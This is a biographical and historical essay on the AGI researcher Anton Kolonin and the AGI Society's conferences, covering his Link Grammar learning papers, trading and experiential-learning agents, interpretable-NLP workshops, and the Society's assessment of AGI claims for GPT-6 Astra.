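# Anton Kolonin and the Artificial General Intelligence conferences

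## Who Kolonin is, and what the AGI conferences are

Anton Kolonin is an artificial intelligence researcher at Novosibirsk State University in Russia and the founder of Aigents, a software project for personal AI agents. Since at least 2013 he has taken part in the annual conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of problems at roughly human level or beyond, rather than one narrow task. He has written papers and hosted workshops for them, reviewed submissions and co-edited the 2025 proceedings. The AGI Society, a nonprofit chaired by the researcher and entrepreneur Ben Goertzel, runs the conferences.

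Kolonin is a candidate of technical sciences, the Russian counterpart of a PhD, according to *Kolonin Anton Germanovich*, his entry in the Russian mathematics database Math-Net.Ru. Aigents existed by 2015, when he published a paper on it as "adaptive personal agents", according to the computer science bibliography dblp. Pavlovskiy (2017), *Research topics 2017*, lists research topics under his name at Novosibirsk, including a way for computers in a network to agree on a shared record by relying on participants' reputation, and the use of machine learning to find opinion leaders in online communication.

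In March 2018 Kolonin gave a talk on offering Aigents services through SingularityNET, an organisation led by Goertzel that develops AI and blockchain software and runs a marketplace for AI services. He described himself in the slides as SingularityNET's "AI and blockchain architect" (Kolonin, 2018, *Integrating social intelligence services Aigents*). In 2022 he listed the same post on the Aigents page for a conference workshop, along with university posts as senior lecturer and lead specialist. He has continued to publish from Novosibirsk. Novosibirsk State University's research portal lists a March 2026 journal article on a cognitive architecture, with Kolonin as sole author, and a 2026 chapter, written with a co-author, on detecting distorted thinking in patients' accounts of themselves.

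Kolonin's affiliations in conference documents seem to change more often than his career did, so they are weak evidence of who employed him at the time. In 2022, two committee lists on the same page gave different affiliations for him, "AIAgents.com" and SingularityNET. In 2023 he was listed under "Webstructor, Russia".

### From a workshop in Bethesda to a yearly conference

In 2006 Goertzel and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, organised a small workshop on AGI in Bethesda, Maryland. Stan Franklin presented LIDA, his model of how the parts of a mind work together. The participants talked about starting a regular conference, and Franklin arranged for the University of Memphis to host the first one in 2008. Goertzel, Wang and the volume's editors tell this history in the memorial to Franklin that opens the 2023 proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Hammer, Alirezaie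 and Strannegård, 2023).

The AGI Society is a Delaware nonprofit whose first board took office in September 2011, "shortly after formation of the Society", according to its *Governance* page. The Society writes that it has hosted the conference series since 2008, presumably counting the early meetings its founders ran before it existed as a legal body.

The leadership has changed little. The AGI Society's *Leadership & Board* lists six of the first board's eight members on the current board: Goertzel as chair, Wang as vice chair, Matt Iklé as treasurer, and Marcus Hutter, Kristinn Thórisson and Joscha Bach. Goertzel also chairs the conferences' steering committee, whose only other member in 2022 was Hutter. Kolonin is on none of these bodies. His roles have been in the yearly work of the conferences.

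Goertzel is the main link between the Society and two other organisations that recur in Kolonin's record. He is chief executive of SingularityNET and chairs both the OpenCog Foundation and the Society, according to the Milken Institute's *Ben Goertzel*. OpenCog is his open-source AGI software project, and Hyperon is its current version. The three bodies are formally separate but share people and resources. Authors with questions about a submission write to a SingularityNET address. The OpenCog Foundation provided the 2025 prize for the best student paper, and the 2026 student prize is named after Hyperon.

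The program committees, whose members review submissions, give a rough measure of the overlap between SingularityNET and the conferences. The AGI Society's web page for the 2022 meeting (AGI-22) lists 12 of the 40 members, including Kolonin, with a SingularityNET affiliation. The 2023 volume lists 4 of 54. Part of the drop comes from how members were listed, since four of the twelve, including Kolonin, returned in 2023 under another affiliation. But Goertzel was not on the 2023 committee and a Swedish group organised that year's meeting in Stockholm, so SingularityNET's weight in the conference evidently depends on who is running it.

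### Why this community has its own conference

According to the Society, the separation arose because AI research began with the aim of building "thinking machines", but the mainstream then moved to solutions for particular domains and problems, and the people who kept the original aim needed a new name for it. The Society used the same wording three years later in *AGI-25*, for its 2025 meeting.

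A design for a whole mind may take years to produce a measurable result, which makes it hard to publish at the large machine-learning conferences, where authors usually have to show an improvement in an experiment. The AGI Society's *Call for Papers* for 2026 allows such work. A regular paper may present new results or "rigorously" describe new ideas, and a short one may be a position paper or a preliminary finding.

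The AGI conferences were never completely separate from mainstream AI research. The mainstream Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence endorsed the 2023 meeting, and past speakers include Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known figures in machine learning. It is also hard to maintain in 2026 that the mainstream has given up on general intelligence, when the largest AI companies name it as their goal. Claes Strannegård, one of the organisers in 2023, conceded in the preface to that year's proceedings that recent AI had become general in a sense, since some systems could translate between many languages or play many games, though he added that no robot could yet work in any home or any factory. The conferences still differ from the mainstream, mostly in method.

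Much of the work there concerns cognitive architectures, which are plans for a complete mind. They specify which kinds of memory the mind has, how it directs attention and chooses goals, and how reasoning and learning pass information to each other. Examples include Franklin's LIDA, OpenCog, and Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a reasoning program in which every belief rests on limited evidence and stays open to revision. NARS and OpenCog both featured in the tutorials and workshops at the 2020 meeting, AGI-20 (proceedings edited by Goertzel, Panov and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial General Intelligence*). In the 2023 contents, four titles mention NARS and three mention language models, even though ChatGPT had made language models famous months earlier.

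Systems that combine symbolic rules with neural networks are the other favourite. A neural network learns patterns from data but stores them as numbers that people cannot easily read, while symbolic rules are readable but somebody, or some program, has to supply them. Researchers who join the two hope to get learning and explicit reasoning in one system. The 2026 organisers planned a special session on such hybrids, and Kolonin has argued the subject before a wider public, in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, with the title *Is it Time for Neuro-Symbolic Integration?*

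Kolonin specialises in language. When he and his fellow organisers introduced their 2022 workshop, they complained that AGI research and language processing had little overlap, that few AGI architectures could understand natural language, and that nearly all language software relied on hard-coded rules. The last point was out of date, because neural models trained on large collections of text already dominated the field. One of the workshop's speakers talked about tuning transformers, the type of network behind those models.

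### AGI-26 and the claims about GPT-6 Astra

The Society held its nineteenth conference, AGI-26, at San Francisco State University and online on 27–30 July 2026, with Iklé as conference chair. Invezz's *AGI-26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (2026) named several of the announced speakers, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the biologist Michael Levin, Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing advocate of hybrid systems. The programme had three themes: the theory of general intelligence, practical routes to it from today's narrow systems, and its consequences for society. The organisers set aside 30 July for an Investor Day.

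It is unclear how large the meetings are. The AGI Society's conference home page, *The People Who Defined AGI. On One Stage*, puts attendance at over 500 a year, including people who follow online. Invezz's announcement gives a figure of "more than 1,000" for the whole series since 2008. The figures can both be true if most people return every year, or if the yearly figure consists largely of online viewers, but neither is a good guide to how many researchers attend in person.

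OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, five weeks after the conference. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that the company suggested AGI might have arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

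The Society pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test, so the Society compared Astra's published results with the tests they have proposed, from Turing's imitation game onwards. It drew some of these from Albert Efimov's survey *Post-Turing Methodology*, given at AGI-20. Another came from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had proposed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

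The comparison gives mixed results. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player must work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software. With software that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of agents. ARC-AGI-3's testers caution that a near-perfect score on their benchmark does not prove AGI.

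Two gaps in the evidence matter more than any single score. Nobody had tried Astra on some of the proposed tests, and for the imitation game the Society had to use results from earlier GPT models. And the proof that OpenAI disclosed that month on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, while Astra formalised and checked it. The Society counted the proof as evidence of what OpenAI can build, not of whether Astra is AGI. That distinction seems right, though the proof still suggests that AGI may not be far off.

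### What the roles involve and how selective they are

Authors submit papers for the proceedings, and members of the program committee review them. In 2023, each submission went to two or three reviewers. For AGI-26, the conference's own site gave a limit of 10 pages for regular papers, while the submission site gave 15. The limit for short communications was 4 pages. Authors present some accepted papers as talks and others as posters, which they stand beside and discuss with attendees. Papers presented as posters can also appear in the proceedings. The AGI-20 volume contains 38 papers, and the conference had 39 talks and posters in total.

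The acceptance figures for 2020 and 2023 come from the prefaces. The others come from the descriptions of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) for AGI-19, Iklé, Kolonin and Bennett's *Artificial General Intelligence* for AGI-25, and Iklé, Franz and colleagues' *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) for AGI-26.

| Meeting | Submissions | Papers accepted | Share | Posters in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
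| AGI-19, Shenzhen | 30 | 16 | 53% | 5 |
| AGI-20, St Petersburg and online | 60 | 22 | 37% | 17 |
| AGI-23, Stockholm | 72 | 36 | 50% | no separate figure |
| AGI-25, Reykjavik | 179 | 72 | 40% | no separate figure |
| AGI-26, San Francisco | 167 | 60 | 36% | no separate figure |

In 2020 the committee accepted 39 of 60 submissions, or 65%, counting posters. The rate looks strict only if posters are left out. Since 2023 submissions have more than doubled and the share accepted has fallen, so a paper in a recent volume faced more competition than one from 2019. Even so, the acceptance rate has mostly been between a third and a half. Publication in the proceedings shows little more than that a few specialists found the work sound enough to discuss.

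The organisers invite keynote speakers, who do not go through this review. There were six in 2023. An invitation reflects a speaker's standing with the organisers and does not require new research.

Workshop hosts apply with a proposal. For AGI-26 they had up to two pages to name the presenters, describe the session and explain in a paragraph its relevance to AGI. Successful hosts get a half or full day and choose the speakers themselves. Standards for those speakers can be low. In 2022 Kolonin and his co-organisers invited papers that the main conference had rejected, along with preprints and talk proposals in other formats. A workshop talk is therefore evidence that the speaker is active and has contacts, but it is weaker evidence of quality than a refereed paper.

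Program committee members review the submissions. The load is modest. In 2023 there were 54 members and 72 submissions, so at two or three reviews per paper, each member would have roughly three or four to write. Members may submit their own papers, as Kolonin did that year. This is normal in a small field, but it means that authors and referees are often colleagues.

The proceedings editors have more responsibility. In 2022 the four editors also chaired the program committee, so they were in charge of selecting the papers. Kolonin edited the 2025 volume with Iklé and Michael Bennett. If the editors chaired the committee that year too, he had a say over all 179 submissions, but the title page lists him only as an editor.

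## The papers he published in the proceedings

Kolonin is an author of nine papers in the AGI conference volumes from 2018 to 2022. The count comes from the dblp bibliography's contents lists for *11th AGI 2018*, *12th AGI 2019*, *14th AGI 2021* and *15th AGI 2022*.

| Meeting | Paper | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-18, Prague | Unsupervised Language Learning in OpenCog | Alex Glushchenko, Andres Suarez, Ben Goertzel, Claudia Castillo, Man Hin Leung, Oleg Baskov |
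| AGI-18, Prague | Resource-Constrained Social Evidence Based Cognitive Model for Empathy-Driven Artificial Intelligence | none |
| AGI-19, Shenzhen | Programmatic Link Grammar Induction for Unsupervised Language Learning | Glushchenko, Suarez, Goertzel, Baskov |
| AGI-21, Palo Alto | Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Experiential Learning in Discrete and Functional Environments | none |
| AGI-21, Palo Alto | Adaptive Multi-strategy Market Making Agent | Ali Raheman, Ikram Ansari |
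| AGI-21, Palo Alto | Unsupervised Context-Driven Question Answering Based on Link Grammar | Vignav Ramesh |
| AGI-22, Seattle | Causal Analysis of Generic Time Series Data Applied for Market Prediction (poster) | Raheman, Mukul Vishwas, Ansari, Juan Pinzon, Alice Ho |
| AGI-22, Seattle | Adaptive Multi-strategy Market-Making Agent for Volatile Markets | Raheman, Glushchenko, Arseniy Fokin, Ansari |
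| AGI-22, Seattle | Brain Principles Programming | Evgenii Vityaev, Andrey Kurpatov, Artem Molchanov |

The order of the names does not reliably show who did what. The AGI Society's 2019 programme lists Kolonin first on the grammar paper, but the printed volume lists Glushchenko first. The society's 2022 list of accepted papers puts Kolonin first on the paper about volatile markets, but the printed volume puts Raheman first. Kolonin was the corresponding author of both grammar papers.

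The AGI-20 volume has no paper by Anton Kolonin. dblp's listing for it, *13th AGI 2020*, includes a paper by Vityaev, Alexander Demin and Yurii A. Kolonin, but the 2021 volume contains separate papers by Yurii and by Anton, so they are almost certainly different people. Anton Kolonin also submitted a paper in 2023. He co-edited the 2025 proceedings, but neither Part I nor Part II contains a paper by him.

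### Learning a grammar from raw text

Link Grammar, which Sleator and Temperley introduced in 1993, treats a sentence as a set of links between pairs of words. Its dictionary gives each word a choice of connectors, which point left or right. In "I like you", the word "like" needs a link to "I" on its left and one to "you" on its right, written as "I- & you+". A set of connectors that a word uses together is called a disjunct. A sentence is grammatical if every word can satisfy one of its disjuncts, no two links cross, and the links connect all the words.

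Writing such a dictionary by hand takes several years per language. Glushchenko, Suarez and colleagues (2018) write in *Unsupervised Language Learning in OpenCog* that even the English one works poorly on chat-room dialects and technical jargon. They wanted a program to write the dictionary from unlabelled plain text. Vepstas and Goertzel (2014) had proposed the plan in *Learning Language from a Large (Unannotated) Corpus*, and the team at SingularityNET and the robot maker Hanson Robotics set out to build and test it.

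The program first counts ordered pairs of words that occur near each other in a sentence. In the version that worked best, close pairs count for more: with a window of six words, a neighbouring pair adds 6 to the count and a pair three words apart adds 2. It then scores each pair by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often the words occur together with how often they would by chance:

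score(x, y) = log2( N(x, y) × N / (N(x) × N(y)) )

Here N(x, y) is the count for the pair, N(x) is the number of pairs with x on the left, N(y) is the number with y on the right, and N is the total number of pairs. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, with x on the left in 100, y on the right in 50, and both in 20. By chance alone, x and y would be expected to occur together 100 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.5 times. The actual count is 40 times that, so the score is log2(20 × 10,000 / (100 × 50)) = log2(40) ≈ 5.3. A pair that occurs exactly as often as expected by chance scores zero.

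Next, the program parses each sentence by finding the tree of links that joins all the words with the highest total score. Programmers call this technique a minimum spanning tree, or MST, although here the program maximises the total. *Interpretable Natural Language Processing* (Kolonin, 2021) gives the example "the cat chased a snake". Apart from links to the start of the sentence, the program joined "the" to "cat", "cat" to "chased", "chased" to "snake" and "a" to "snake", as a linguist would.

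These trees have no labels or parts of speech. To get those, the program describes each word by the connectors it has used across the corpus, reduces the description to fewer dimensions, and clusters the words. "Cat" and "dog" should end up together because they link to the same sorts of words. A stricter alternative merges only words with identical entries. Finally, the program replaces words with their clusters in the observed links and writes the result as a Link Grammar dictionary.

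The researchers tested the dictionary by giving it to the standard Link Grammar parser. Parse-ability is the share of the text that the parser can parse with the learned grammar. Parse-quality is how closely the parser's links match reference parses, either made by hand or produced with the existing English dictionary. The researchers acknowledged that only parse-quality shows whether the grammar makes linguistic sense.

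### What the 2018 experiments found

An attempt to learn a grammar from real books failed. The collection, from Project Gutenberg, had 324,000 distinct words and 12 million links between them, and it included foreign-language texts and stray symbols. When the researchers described words by their neighbours, the data were too sparse to yield sensible groups. They then described words by connectors and kept only words with more than 85 different neighbours. That left about 31,000 words, which accounted for 76% of the links, and recognisable clusters appeared for numbers, proper names, parts of speech and whole languages. But the text was too inconsistent for the next step, learning the grammar, so they put it aside.

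They went on to very small corpora. One, in a language called Turtle, had three-word sentences in a fixed order. Another had English sentences of four or five words with no ambiguous words, and a variant added two ambiguous ones, "board" and "saw". The method of counting pairs made a large difference to how well the MST parses matched the handmade ones:

| How the program counted pairs | Turtle | English |
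|---|---|---|
| All pairs in a window, close pairs weighted more | 92% | 66% |
| Pairs linked in random parses | 92% | 60% |
| All pairs in a window, equal weight | 50% | 50% |

For Turtle, the learned grammar reached 100% on both tests. For English, parse-ability ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the settings, and parse-quality from 50% to 65%. Glushchenko and colleagues concluded that a program can learn a formal grammar with an accuracy of 50–100%. That summary is generous, because the 100% scores come from a three-word toy language and, for English, from the weaker of the two tests, and because their main conclusion concerns learning from reference parses, which people had made or checked. They also tested the grammar on the same sentences the program had learned it from.

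The researchers acknowledged much of this. They doubted whether plain text was enough without some connection to the world or feedback on mistakes. They planned to test on new sentences later. Their program ignored word endings, which carry much of the grammar in a language like Russian. It also ran only once from start to finish, so it could not use the resulting grammar to improve the original parses.

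In their 2018 master's thesis, *Statistical parsing and unambiguous word representation in OpenCog's Unsupervised Language Learning project*, team members Castillo-Domenech and Suarez-Madrigal separated the senses of ambiguous words beforehand and found that this improved the parses slightly or not significantly.

### The trouble with the parses

*Programmatic Link Grammar Induction for Unsupervised Language Learning* (Glushchenko, Suarez et al., 2019), from AGI-19, describes the learner and its tests in detail, applies them to artificial and real text, and calls the results preliminary. An email exchange from that April, *Testing the same unsupervisedly learned grammars on different kinds of corpora* (Vepstas, 2019), gives a better idea of where the project stood. In it, Vepstas discussed new figures with Kolonin and Goertzel.

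Kolonin gave the learner correct parses of children's books from Project Gutenberg and checked the grammar it learned against the same parses. Parse-ability was 62% over all sentences. The F1 score, which combines the share of the grammar's links that are correct with the share of correct links that it finds, was 0.65 out of 1. On sentences in which every word had occurred at least five times, both scores were perfect.

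Vepstas was delighted by the perfect score until he realised that the input parses had already been correct. He wrote that such a score mostly proved that the code had few bugs. Goertzel thought the result was slightly more useful than that, because it identified a combination of clustering and rule learning that worked when the parses were good. Kolonin warned that his strict merging method was over-fitting, meaning that it memorised the material instead of finding general rules, and he expected worse results from MST parses.

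Goertzel and Vepstas's main disagreement was over what to fix. Goertzel thought the whole problem now was to get better parses, since the MST parses were far more than 30% wrong. Vepstas expected the later stages to filter out the noise. He reasoned that clustering should strengthen the correct links because they recur, while the wrong ones are scattered. He predicted that parses with 30% errors could still yield a grammar more than 80% accurate. He proposed adding known amounts of error to perfect parses and measuring the result, and Goertzel asked Kolonin to add the test to the team's list.

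By 2021 the evidence favoured Goertzel's diagnosis, at least for the software they had. Kolonin reported a correlation of at least 0.9 between the quality of the parses and the quality of the grammar, so errors in the parses were carrying over into the grammar. Vepstas had already said that any strong dependence on the parses would show a fault in the later stages, so he could answer that Kolonin's result showed such a fault.

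The other finding was worse for the project. MST parses were no better than "sequential" ones, in which the program simply links each word to the next. Nor were parses based on information from BERT, a neural language model from Google. Sequential parsing is more accurate than it sounds. In "the cat chased a snake", it gets three of the four links right and misses only the one from "chased" to "snake". But it uses no statistics, so on this evidence the counting and scoring had not improved the parses. Kolonin's next idea was to feed the program simple material first and harder material later.

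In *On Unsupervised Training of Link Grammar Based Language Models*, Mikhaylovskiy (2022) argued that the method is flawed at its foundations because learning from word pairs alone ignores context. He connected this with the approach's "unimpressive results". The argument is persuasive because a pair gets one score for the whole corpus, whatever sentence it occurs in. It does not rule out learning a Link Grammar in some other way.

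Others continued work on the subject at the conferences. At AGI-20, Goertzel, Suarez and Gino Yu presented a paper on guiding the learner with probabilities from a transformer. Vepstas had two papers on learning grammar and structure at AGI-22. Meanwhile, neural models learned to write fluent prose from unlabelled text, which had been the hard part of the problem. They have not produced a dictionary that a person can read and correct, and this is now the best reason to continue with the Link Grammar approach.

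### From grammar to answering questions

In *Natural Language Generation Using Link Grammar for General Conversational Intelligence*, Vignav Ramesh and Kolonin (2021) used Link Grammar in the other direction, to produce sentences. They presented this as an interpretable alternative to neural networks, which they said needed "extensive supervised training". By then, this was not true of language models, including the BERT model that Kolonin's own project had tried.

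Their generator takes a list of words and goes through the possible orders. It rejects those that would need crossing links or leave a word unconnected, and checks in the dictionary whether neighbouring words can link. It also needs to allow for neighbours with no direct link, such as "is" and "a" in "is a human", where both words attach to "human". Five words have 120 possible orders, and the number grows very quickly as words are added.

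The two researchers tested the generator on 92 sentences from the small English corpus, using a learned dictionary of 42 words in five clusters. With the full English dictionary, the generator more often returned several sentences, only one of them correct, because the words had more possible uses. The researchers also tested it on 54 sentences from the novel *Anne's House of Dreams*. The program could not determine from grammar alone whether the cat caught the mouse or the mouse caught the cat.

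Their AGI-21 paper was about question answering, the intended application. In Kolonin's design, the program parses the question with Link Grammar, identifies the concepts it connects, looks for the answer among their relationships, and passes the words to the generator. Swapping subject and object, as with the cat and the mouse, is a more serious problem here because the resulting answer is grammatical but false. A large language model would now be the obvious tool for the task, but the Link Grammar design still has the advantage that a person can follow each step and find the mistake.

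### Markets and brain principles

Three of the nine papers concern trading. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same asset at once and earns the difference between the two prices, but can lose heavily if the price moves suddenly. Raheman, Kolonin and Ansari presented a market-making agent at AGI-21 that adapts by drawing on several strategies. The next year, they and two additional authors, Glushchenko and Fokin, extended the idea to volatile markets in a longer paper.

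The AGI-22 poster was about predicting markets through causal analysis of data over time. Kolonin had already worked on this for two cryptocurrency ventures, Autonio and SingularityDAO. His 2021 slides describe tracking the mood of posts about bitcoin on Twitter and Reddit, along with phrases typical of distorted thinking, such as "will fail" for catastrophising. He looked for patterns in the posts that came before price changes, and treated the time lag as a sign of cause. A lag is weak evidence of causation, because one piece of news can upset people within minutes and move the price an hour later.

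Kolonin was not the only one to bring trading to the AGI conferences. James Oswald's paper at AGI-22 was titled *Market Prediction as a Task for AGI Agents*. Trading tests whether an agent can adapt when conditions change, though it may seem a narrow subject for a conference on general intelligence, and success at it is weak evidence of the agent's abilities elsewhere.

*Brain Principles Programming*, also from AGI-22, belongs to a different line of work that models an artificial mind on the brain. Its first author, Vityaev, had written with Kolonin about collective intelligence in 2016. Kolonin continued the brain-based work in 2026, combining it with his earlier research on learning from experience.

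### Learning from experience, 2021 and 2026

An agent that learns from experience tries things out and adjusts to the rewards, punishments and surprises that follow. In his solo paper at AGI-21, Kolonin tested such an agent on a simple game of ping-pong against a wall. Kolonin and Krykov summarised and extended the experiment in *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (2026).

The agent keeps a record of the situations it has been in and the moves between them. When it receives a reward or punishment, it changes the value of every step since the previous reward or punishment. In Q-learning, a standard method, credit spreads more gradually from later states to earlier ones. Kolonin also kept gains and losses as separate quantities, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds them into a single number.

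The main finding was that the agent learned more slowly, and under some conditions never learned to play, when punishment for missing the ball counted as much as reward for hitting it. Kolonin attributes this to punishment discouraging the agent from trying new strategies. When reward counted for more, the agent learned in every condition tested. According to prospect theory, the account of human choice on which the work draws, people tend to do the opposite and weigh losses more heavily than gains.

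The 2026 paper puts this into a general model of the psyche, which Kolonin and Krykov compare to an operating system. The state of an agent consists of its sensations, its actions and its needs. Each need has a lasting priority x, part of the agent's "personality profile", and a current level of dissatisfaction y. Motivation is the product, z = x · y. If food has priority 0.9 and dissatisfaction 0.2, while curiosity has 0.3 and 0.9, the products are 0.18 and 0.27, and curiosity wins for now. (They call this a scalar product, which would give one number for all needs together, but they use the result as a list with one entry per need.)

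Reward is then the fall in dissatisfaction, weighted by priority:

r = x · (y before − y after)

They also add rewards for predicting correctly and for saving energy. To choose an action, the agent compares the states it might reach and picks the one with the best combination of usefulness and probability, which in the simplest case is the product of the two.

The evidence covers very little of this theory of the whole psyche, which one ping-pong game cannot test. The experiment included four needs (reward, avoiding punishment, novelty and predictability), but the researchers varied the priorities of only the first two. The results confirmed the 2021 finding about punishment, but the researchers gave no scores, and they call the implementation minimal. It is unclear whether they presented the work at AGI-26.

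### Do any of the papers deal with safety?

None of the nine papers is mainly about safety. The 2026 paper discusses "existential" risk at length, but Kolonin and Krykov mean threats to the survival of the agent or its society, which the agent is supposed to minimise. The ping-pong result has an implication for safety that they don't discuss. They found that the agent learned best when it gave punishment less weight, but punishment is one way people can teach an agent not to do something.

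Kolonin's other solo paper, *Resource-Constrained Social Evidence Based Cognitive Model for Empathy-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2018), is the closest to the subject. In it, he argued that fixed rules cannot make an AGI friendly to people. He argued that it has to learn their values by living among them, and that this requires a model of how beliefs spread between individuals.

In his model, an agent has some core beliefs that it never questions. It judges everything else by a formula, which in simplified form is:

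acceptance = evidence × fit with core beliefs × support from others

Support from others is a sum over the people who endorse the claim, each weighted by the beliefs they share with the agent. The terms are multiplied, so a zero in any one makes acceptance zero. This happens, however strong the evidence, when a claim has no connection with the agent's core beliefs or when only strangers who share none of its beliefs endorse it. Limited memory adds to the effect because the agent forgets weakly held claims first. Claims it keeps accepting can become core beliefs and no longer be checked.

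Kolonin concluded that a mixed society with no common interest or threat will split into groups that share hardly any values. He also thought the model could help a society resist psychological manipulation. He had not yet run simulations, and relied on the model's agreement with known findings in social psychology.

The paper does not show that its model would make an agent safe. Kolonin was building the idea into Aigents, as a news assistant that learned what interested its owner and the owner's contacts, and he expected that "what agent learns from its master can not be turned into evil". But an agent that takes its values from its owner will take bad ones from a bad owner, and by Kolonin's own formula it would then ignore outsiders who objected. He returned to the model in a journal article, *Cognitive architecture and behavioral model based on social evidence and resource constraints*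 (2026), still aiming both to explain human behaviour and to guide the design of AI agents.

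## Talks, workshops and committee work

Kolonin's earliest known talk at an AGI conference was "The Emerging World Wide Mind", on the evening of 1 August 2013 in Beijing. The AGI Society's *Schedule* for AGI-13 lists it as the last of four talks in a special session on "AGI in Asia", which Goertzel and Bo An chaired. The other three speakers worked at Chinese institutions, and two of them talked about robots that acquire knowledge or skills. The schedule lists Kolonin's affiliation only as "Novosibirsk".

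His argument at that session is unknown. The Society put all the videos it had online and linked to recordings of nearly every other session, but this one has no links to slides or video.

Seven years later, Kolonin was a keynote speaker at AGI-20, held online in June 2020. The AGI Society's *Keynotes* page lists his talk for SingularityNET as "On Global Brain and AGI co-evolution". The other keynote speakers were Goertzel, Joscha Bach, the roboticist David Hanson, Valery Tarasov of Bauman Moscow State Technical University and Andrey Chertok of Sberbank. The page includes a long abstract for Tarasov's talk but only a title for Kolonin's.

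The "global brain" is the old idea that people and computers connected by the internet are coming to work like one large mind. The word "co-evolution" in the title suggests that Kolonin expected AGI and this network to shape each other, which would fit his 2018 paper on how beliefs spread through a society. If so, he may well have talked about who controls the network and whose values it takes on. But this is a guess from the title, and there is no record of what he said about risk, control or governance in either talk.

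### The first INLP workshop

The workshops are much better documented. They covered interpretable natural language processing (INLP), which is language software whose learned rules a person can read and correct. The organisers wanted programs that could learn a language, understand messages and write them in a way that people could follow. They hoped to build such programs into early AGI systems.

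The first workshop was on 15 October 2021, the opening day of AGI-21. According to Aigents, Kolonin organised it with Vignav Ramesh, a research intern at SingularityNET, and Linas Vepstas of the OpenCog Foundation gave the keynote. The workshop was essentially online, and people at the conference hotel in Palo Alto watched the webinar in a viewing room.

The two organisers gave three of the five one-hour sessions. Vepstas began with a talk on learning symbolic representations without supervision. Kolonin followed with one session on learning a Link Grammar from text and another on detecting moods and topics in posts. Ramesh talked about generating sentences and about segmentation, which means finding sentence boundaries in text without punctuation. Robert Freeman presented a method of parsing with vectors of word associations, which also appeared as a paper in the AGI-21 proceedings.

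### Kolonin's case for models that people can repair

In his 2021 slides, Kolonin argued that errors and blind spots in training data lead to faulty models. He wrote that explainable AI helps people find the faults, while interpretable AI also lets them fix the model "with no overtraining". He presumably meant "without retraining", since the Russian word *pereobuchenie* can mean either.

Kolonin began by roughly estimating that language software matches the human answer in 76–96% of cases. He attributed the rest to four causes, each responsible for 1–8%: the software does better than the human, the training text contains typing errors, the training text lacks the necessary data, or the software lacks human-level intelligence. Two of these are faults in the data, which a more intelligent model would not necessarily remove. His ideal was to trace mistakes back to the data and correct them there.

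Kolonin was sceptical of explanations produced after a model has made its decision. LIME, a widely used tool, explains one decision of an opaque model by fitting a simple model to its behaviour on similar inputs. Rohan Rathore, a student at Novosibirsk, had used it on a program that classifies film reviews as positive or not. LIME can show which words influenced a classification, but it does not change how the program will classify later reviews. Kolonin commented that some errors "may be better avoided in advance rather than found excuses later".

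Kolonin's alternative was the pattern language in Aigents, in which a pattern is a tree of words joined by AND and OR. To recognise a report about a drug, the program looks for "acetaminophen" OR "tylenol" OR "aspirin", together with a word such as "reduces" or "treats" and the name of a complaint. Kolonin's example was a news story about Tylenol and existential anxiety, from which the program was to extract the drug, the diagnosis and the effect. If the program misses a story because the writer used another brand name, a person can add that name to the list and see exactly what has changed. A neural classifier would usually have to be retrained on more examples.

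The argument is convincing for a small set of patterns. With thousands of them, a correction in one place can cause errors in another, and somebody still has to write the patterns or check the ones a program has learned. The slides describe no experiments on repair, so they don't show how long a correction takes or how often it breaks something else. Researchers have since found ways to change particular facts in a neural network without retraining all of it, though often with side effects, so the contrast between readable and opaque models is less sharp than Kolonin made it.

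This is nevertheless the part of his workshop material most relevant to AI safety, because people who can see why a system went wrong and correct that one fault have more control over it than people who can only retrain it and hope it improves.

### The clash with Goertzel's workshop

Kolonin's workshop was one of three at AGI-21. Goertzel, Iklé and Potapov note in the preface to the proceedings that the other two were on NARS and on combining neural and symbolic methods in AGI architectures. Goertzel's workshop ran at the same time as Kolonin's.

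In January 2022, Kolonin (2022), in *AGI-2022/INLP*, asked the Link Grammar mailing list for talks. He wrote that he would propose a second workshop if he received at least some expressions of interest. Vepstas replied that he had "no opinion about the workshop". He thought it was good to talk, but it had been "painful to have Ben's workshop run in parallel", and Goertzel had then told him it was his own fault for going to the wrong one. Vepstas wanted a broader audience and thought the main conference might provide it.

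Kolonin copied Goertzel and Iklé on his reply. He agreed that simultaneous workshops were "a pain" and joked that "personal digital twin technology has to be advanced". He suggested that Vepstas submit his papers to the main conference, and that they decide about the workshop once they knew whether anyone else wanted to take part.

The timetable mattered to Vepstas because he works on OpenCog, and many of the people most likely to follow his research were presumably in Goertzel's room. He also had few other outlets. He told Kolonin that the preprint server arXiv accepted his mathematics but rejected his AI papers, and that journals charged several thousand dollars in fees, which he could not afford as an independent researcher.

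Vepstas got his wider audience at AGI-22, where he presented his results on grammar learning in the main programme as well as at the workshop. But the clash recurred on 19 August 2022, when the AGI Society's programme had INLP in one room from 9 am to 1 pm and Goertzel's all-day OpenCog Hyperon workshop in another. It happened again in 2024. The conference sets aside a single day for workshops, so a half-day session can hardly avoid overlapping with an all-day one.

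### The workshops from 2022 to 2024

Vepstas and Tatiana Shavrina joined Kolonin and Ramesh as organisers for 2022. Shavrina led language teams at SberDevices, part of the Russian banking group Sber, and at the Moscow research institute AIRI. The Aigents page for that year listed new topics, including dialogue systems and methods of probing what a language model has learned.

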